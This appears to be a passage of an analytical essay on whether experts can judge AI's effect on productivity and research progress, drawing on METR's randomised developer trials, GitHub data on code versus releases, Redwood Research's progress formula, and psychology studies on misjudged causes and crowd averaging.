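*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants wrote open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

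Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the draw, they could not appear more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

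| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Prediction by 34 economists | 39% shorter |
| Prediction by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' own prediction | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what anyone expected.

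Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the unreliability of the AI's code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some also said that AI made the work less effortful, which may have led them to believe it took less time.

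The slowdown may not apply to other programmers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined trials at three large companies with 4,867 developers and found that an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%. The METR study matters for the AI Impacts surveys because its developers misjudged the effect.

In most ways, METR's developers had an easier question to answer than AI Impacts' respondents. They were judging their own work over a few months, and they had done 45% of the tasks without AI, which gave them something to compare with. AI Impacts' respondents had to judge a whole field over a decade, and none of them had seen how the decade would have gone otherwise. But fewer than half of METR's developers had used Cursor before, whereas many AI researchers have worked with chips and datasets for their entire careers.

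### Newer tools

AI tools improved quickly after the trial. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

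METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit of AI. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without it, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. One participant held back any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

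The direction of the effect has therefore probably changed since early 2025, but there is still little sign that people know its size. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, and the median estimate for speed was 3 times. METR designed two of the value questions to get roughly the same answer, but they did not.

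Looking back, respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That was during the first trial, when AI was slowing METR's developers down. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who presumably know the trial best, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine published work by two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

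People may correctly judge how much faster AI makes them at a task and still overestimate the value of the result, because AI makes it tempting to do things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might get an interactive chart of some data in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may hardly help the project. METR (2026) used records of AI-assisted coding by seven of its staff to estimate that they finished those tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster with AI. The study's author believes their productivity actually rose by substantially less.

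One way around this problem is to give everyone the same task. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot didn't measure how much either model helped compared with working without AI.

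### Activity and output

Programmers see their code every day but finish products much less often. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) show how large the gap between writing code and finishing products can be in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

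| Measure | Level with AI tools, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In the four app marketplaces they also studied, the number of new apps had increased, but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

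Developers in this study chose when to adopt AI, whereas METR's trials assigned it at random. The data also omit most software that companies write for internal use. But an error would have to be very large to account for the whole gap between a 180% increase in commits and a 30% increase in releases.

A developer who judged AI by the amount of code it writes would greatly overestimate its effect on finished software. AI researchers could make a similar mistake about computing. Extra chips shorten the queue for experiments the same day, while a new colleague's best idea may take a year to produce results. If respondents judged each input by how visible its effects were, they would have rated computing too highly. Nobody has tested this, and the evidence from programmers concerns AI assistance rather than computing.

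### Faster work and faster progress

AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, asked a small group of researchers how much AI assistance was multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress. Their answers came to about 1.2, but AI 2027 listed only 1.05 for December 2024. One of its forecasters explained that researchers tend to underestimate how much of a gain in labour fails to speed up progress. Judging by their other answers, at least two respondents had not understood the difference between a gain in labour and a gain in progress.

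A critic worried that cutting a 20% speed-up to 5% after the fact could hide an important signal. The forecasters had other reasons for the lower figure, including a different baseline year and their own views, but they had not chosen a correction method in advance. Without one, surveyors can easily adjust results to match what they already believed.

The size of the correction depends on how much progress relies on labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a rough formula:

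pace of algorithmic progress = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

If researchers work 1.2 times as fast with the same compute, algorithms improve 1.11 times as fast. Redwood Research also considers an exponent of 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible, which would lower the 1.11 to 1.06. The objection to the survey is therefore reasonable, but 1.05 is at the low end of the range.

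The gap is wider when people start from a more visible measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this could mean for research. In the simplest model, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, their output rises with the square root of the amount of code. Redwood Research's formula then converts labour into algorithmic progress. Redwood Research also assumes algorithms produce two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs produce the rest.

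| Quantity | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code added per day | 8 times |
| Research output per person | 2.8 times |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 1.8 times |
| Pace of AI progress overall | 1.5 times |

Kwa's own estimate for the second row is about 2.5, because AI may write longer code than people do, and researchers may ask it for programs they barely need. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions. But even using the table's figures, someone who assumed progress had grown as much as code would be wrong by a factor of five.

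In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate that AI had raised their output fourfold. The Redwood Research article gave a 1.55-fold speed-up in labour as more likely. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for relying on an earlier staff survey, citing the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

Later evidence has been more supportive of the staff's judgment. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining company data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean a 1.8-fold speed-up from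 AI alone. Redwood Research had calculated that a fourfold speed-up in labour would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

This does not prove that the staff were right in March, because they had better models by the autumn. METR's estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its analysis of the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, researchers may not always exaggerate.

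### Why people misjudge causes

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson examine how well people know the reasons for their own behaviour. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

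Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what causes their behaviour, and instead explain it with a theory of what usually causes such behaviour. Their explanation is right only if the theory is. METR's trial fits this account. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after months of experience to the contrary they still estimated the saving at 20%. AI researchers who say that computing drove progress may likewise be repeating their field's common view, which could be right or wrong.

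Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that no single shopper could have noticed the effect of position, because it appears only when you compare many shoppers' choices. AI researchers are in the same situation, since they have seen only one history of their field. They can be excused for their mistakes, but their answers are no more accurate as a result.

Survey respondents probably had better grounds for their answers about computing than for those about researcher effort. Researchers regularly train the same model with different amounts of compute, so they know what less compute does to a single project. Very few have seen the same project carried out by half as many people. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that expert intuition deserves trust only where there are regular patterns to learn and good feedback. Those conditions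 hold reasonably well for a training run but not for the history of a whole field. However, the survey question about computing also required respondents to guess how companies would have responded to higher prices.

People also misjudge their share of joint work. In 1979, Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked each spouse in 37 married couples how much of the responsibility they had for 20 household activities. For 16 of the 20, the spouses' shares added up to more than 100% on average. The activities included unflattering ones, such as causing arguments, so vanity cannot be the whole explanation. Ross and Sicoly thought that people remember their own contributions more easily. Eugene Caruso, Nicholas Epley and Max Bazerman found in 2006 that academics who write papers together also claim too much credit, though less so after thinking about each colleague's contribution.

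### Did researchers flatter themselves?

Researcher effort ranked at or near the bottom in every AI Impacts survey. Simple self-flattery cannot have produced that ranking, because researcher effort should have scored highly if AI researchers claimed credit as these couples and co-authors did. If respondents favoured their own profession a little, the real gap between computing and researcher effort is even wider than in the surveys. The low rank is also consistent with the measured returns to research effort.

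However, respondents who imagine a field with half as many researchers probably picture themselves among those who remain. They could think highly of their own work and still believe that losing half of everyone else's would make little difference. Ross and Sicoly's explanation also implies that respondents would underestimate what the missing colleagues did, because people remember their own contributions best.

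Pride could also have affected other answers. Researchers who credit algorithms are praising the kind of work they do, and the median for algorithms was 50% in both 2016 and 2022. Those who credit computing can blame a shortage of chips for their slow projects. The low mark for researcher effort is therefore some evidence of honesty, but it does not show that the answers are free of self-interest.

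### When averaging helps

The best argument for trusting the surveys is that many people answered them. In 1907, Francis Galton examined 787 guesses of the weight of an ox at a country fair. Individual guesses were often poor, but those that were too high balanced those that were too low, and the median was 1,207 pounds, close to the true weight of 1,198.

The AI Impacts respondents had some of the same advantages. They answered separately and had direct experience of AI research. In 2022, nearly 150 of them probably answered each question about causes. Their errors may partly cancel out, for example if someone who has spent a month waiting for chips overestimates the effect of computing and someone with plenty of chips underestimates it.

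Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose everyone's answer is wrong by the same b points, and individual errors with a standard deviation of s come on top. The typical error of the average of n answers is

√(b² + s²/n)

If b is 10 points and s is 30, the typical error is about 32 points for one respondent, 10.3 for 150 and 10.0 for 1,500. Adding people beyond the first hundred or so barely reduces the error. An analyst also can't detect the shared error from the answers alone, because shifting them all by 10 points doesn't change their spread.

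In METR's trial, the economists and the machine learning experts predicted the result from a detailed description of the study, and METR offered them money for accuracy. Their average predictions were one percentage point apart, but both were more than 55 points from the result. Both groups had probably read the same earlier studies, most of which had found that AI made programmers faster, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

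AI researchers also read the same papers on scaling and attend the same conferences, and those surveyed all saw the same wording and example answers. They can therefore make the same mistake even when they work separately. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues demonstrated a more direct influence by showing people one another's guesses about factual questions. The guesses moved closer together, but the group did not become more accurate.

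The ranking of the five inputs is more reliable than the percentages, because an error that affects all five equally doesn't change their order. But any respondents who took the question about the price of computing to be about total compute misjudged only one input, which could change the order. If many did, a larger survey would give a more precise estimate but wouldn't remove the error.

### Predicting and explaining

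People can be good at predicting outcomes without being good at identifying causes. In METR's first trial, developers knew fairly well which tasks would take longer but were wrong about whether AI helped. The correlation between their predicted and actual task times was 0.64 when they used AI and 0.59 when they did not.

Developers' predictions of how long tasks will take can correlate with the actual times even if they are wrong about whether AI saves time. Suppose three tasks would take one, two and four hours without AI. A developer who believes that AI saves a fifth of the time predicts 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 hours. If AI instead adds a fifth, the tasks take 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8 hours. The predictions correlate perfectly with the actual times, although the developer expected AI to speed up the work and it slowed the work down.

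People can also understand the causes of progress and still predict it badly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's later estimate of about 2 times for Anthropic. His formula for turning faster labour into faster progress may still be sound, since he could have simply underestimated how quickly the AI tools would improve.

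Respondents sometimes misunderstand the question. In METR's pilot with forecasters, the organisers carefully defined a threefold acceleration in AI progress, but the participants' written reasoning suggested that some had understood it differently. For all these reasons, the AI Impacts respondents' record on when AI will reach various milestones is weak evidence of how well they judge causes, since they could extend a trend correctly without knowing what produced it.

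A fairer test would have researchers predict the results of experiments that change one input. Ho and Whitfill have proposed giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Before such an experiment began, the organisers could ask AI researchers how much less a team would discover with half the compute, and how much less with half the staff. The results would show whether researchers can judge the effect of each input over a few months, but not over a decade.
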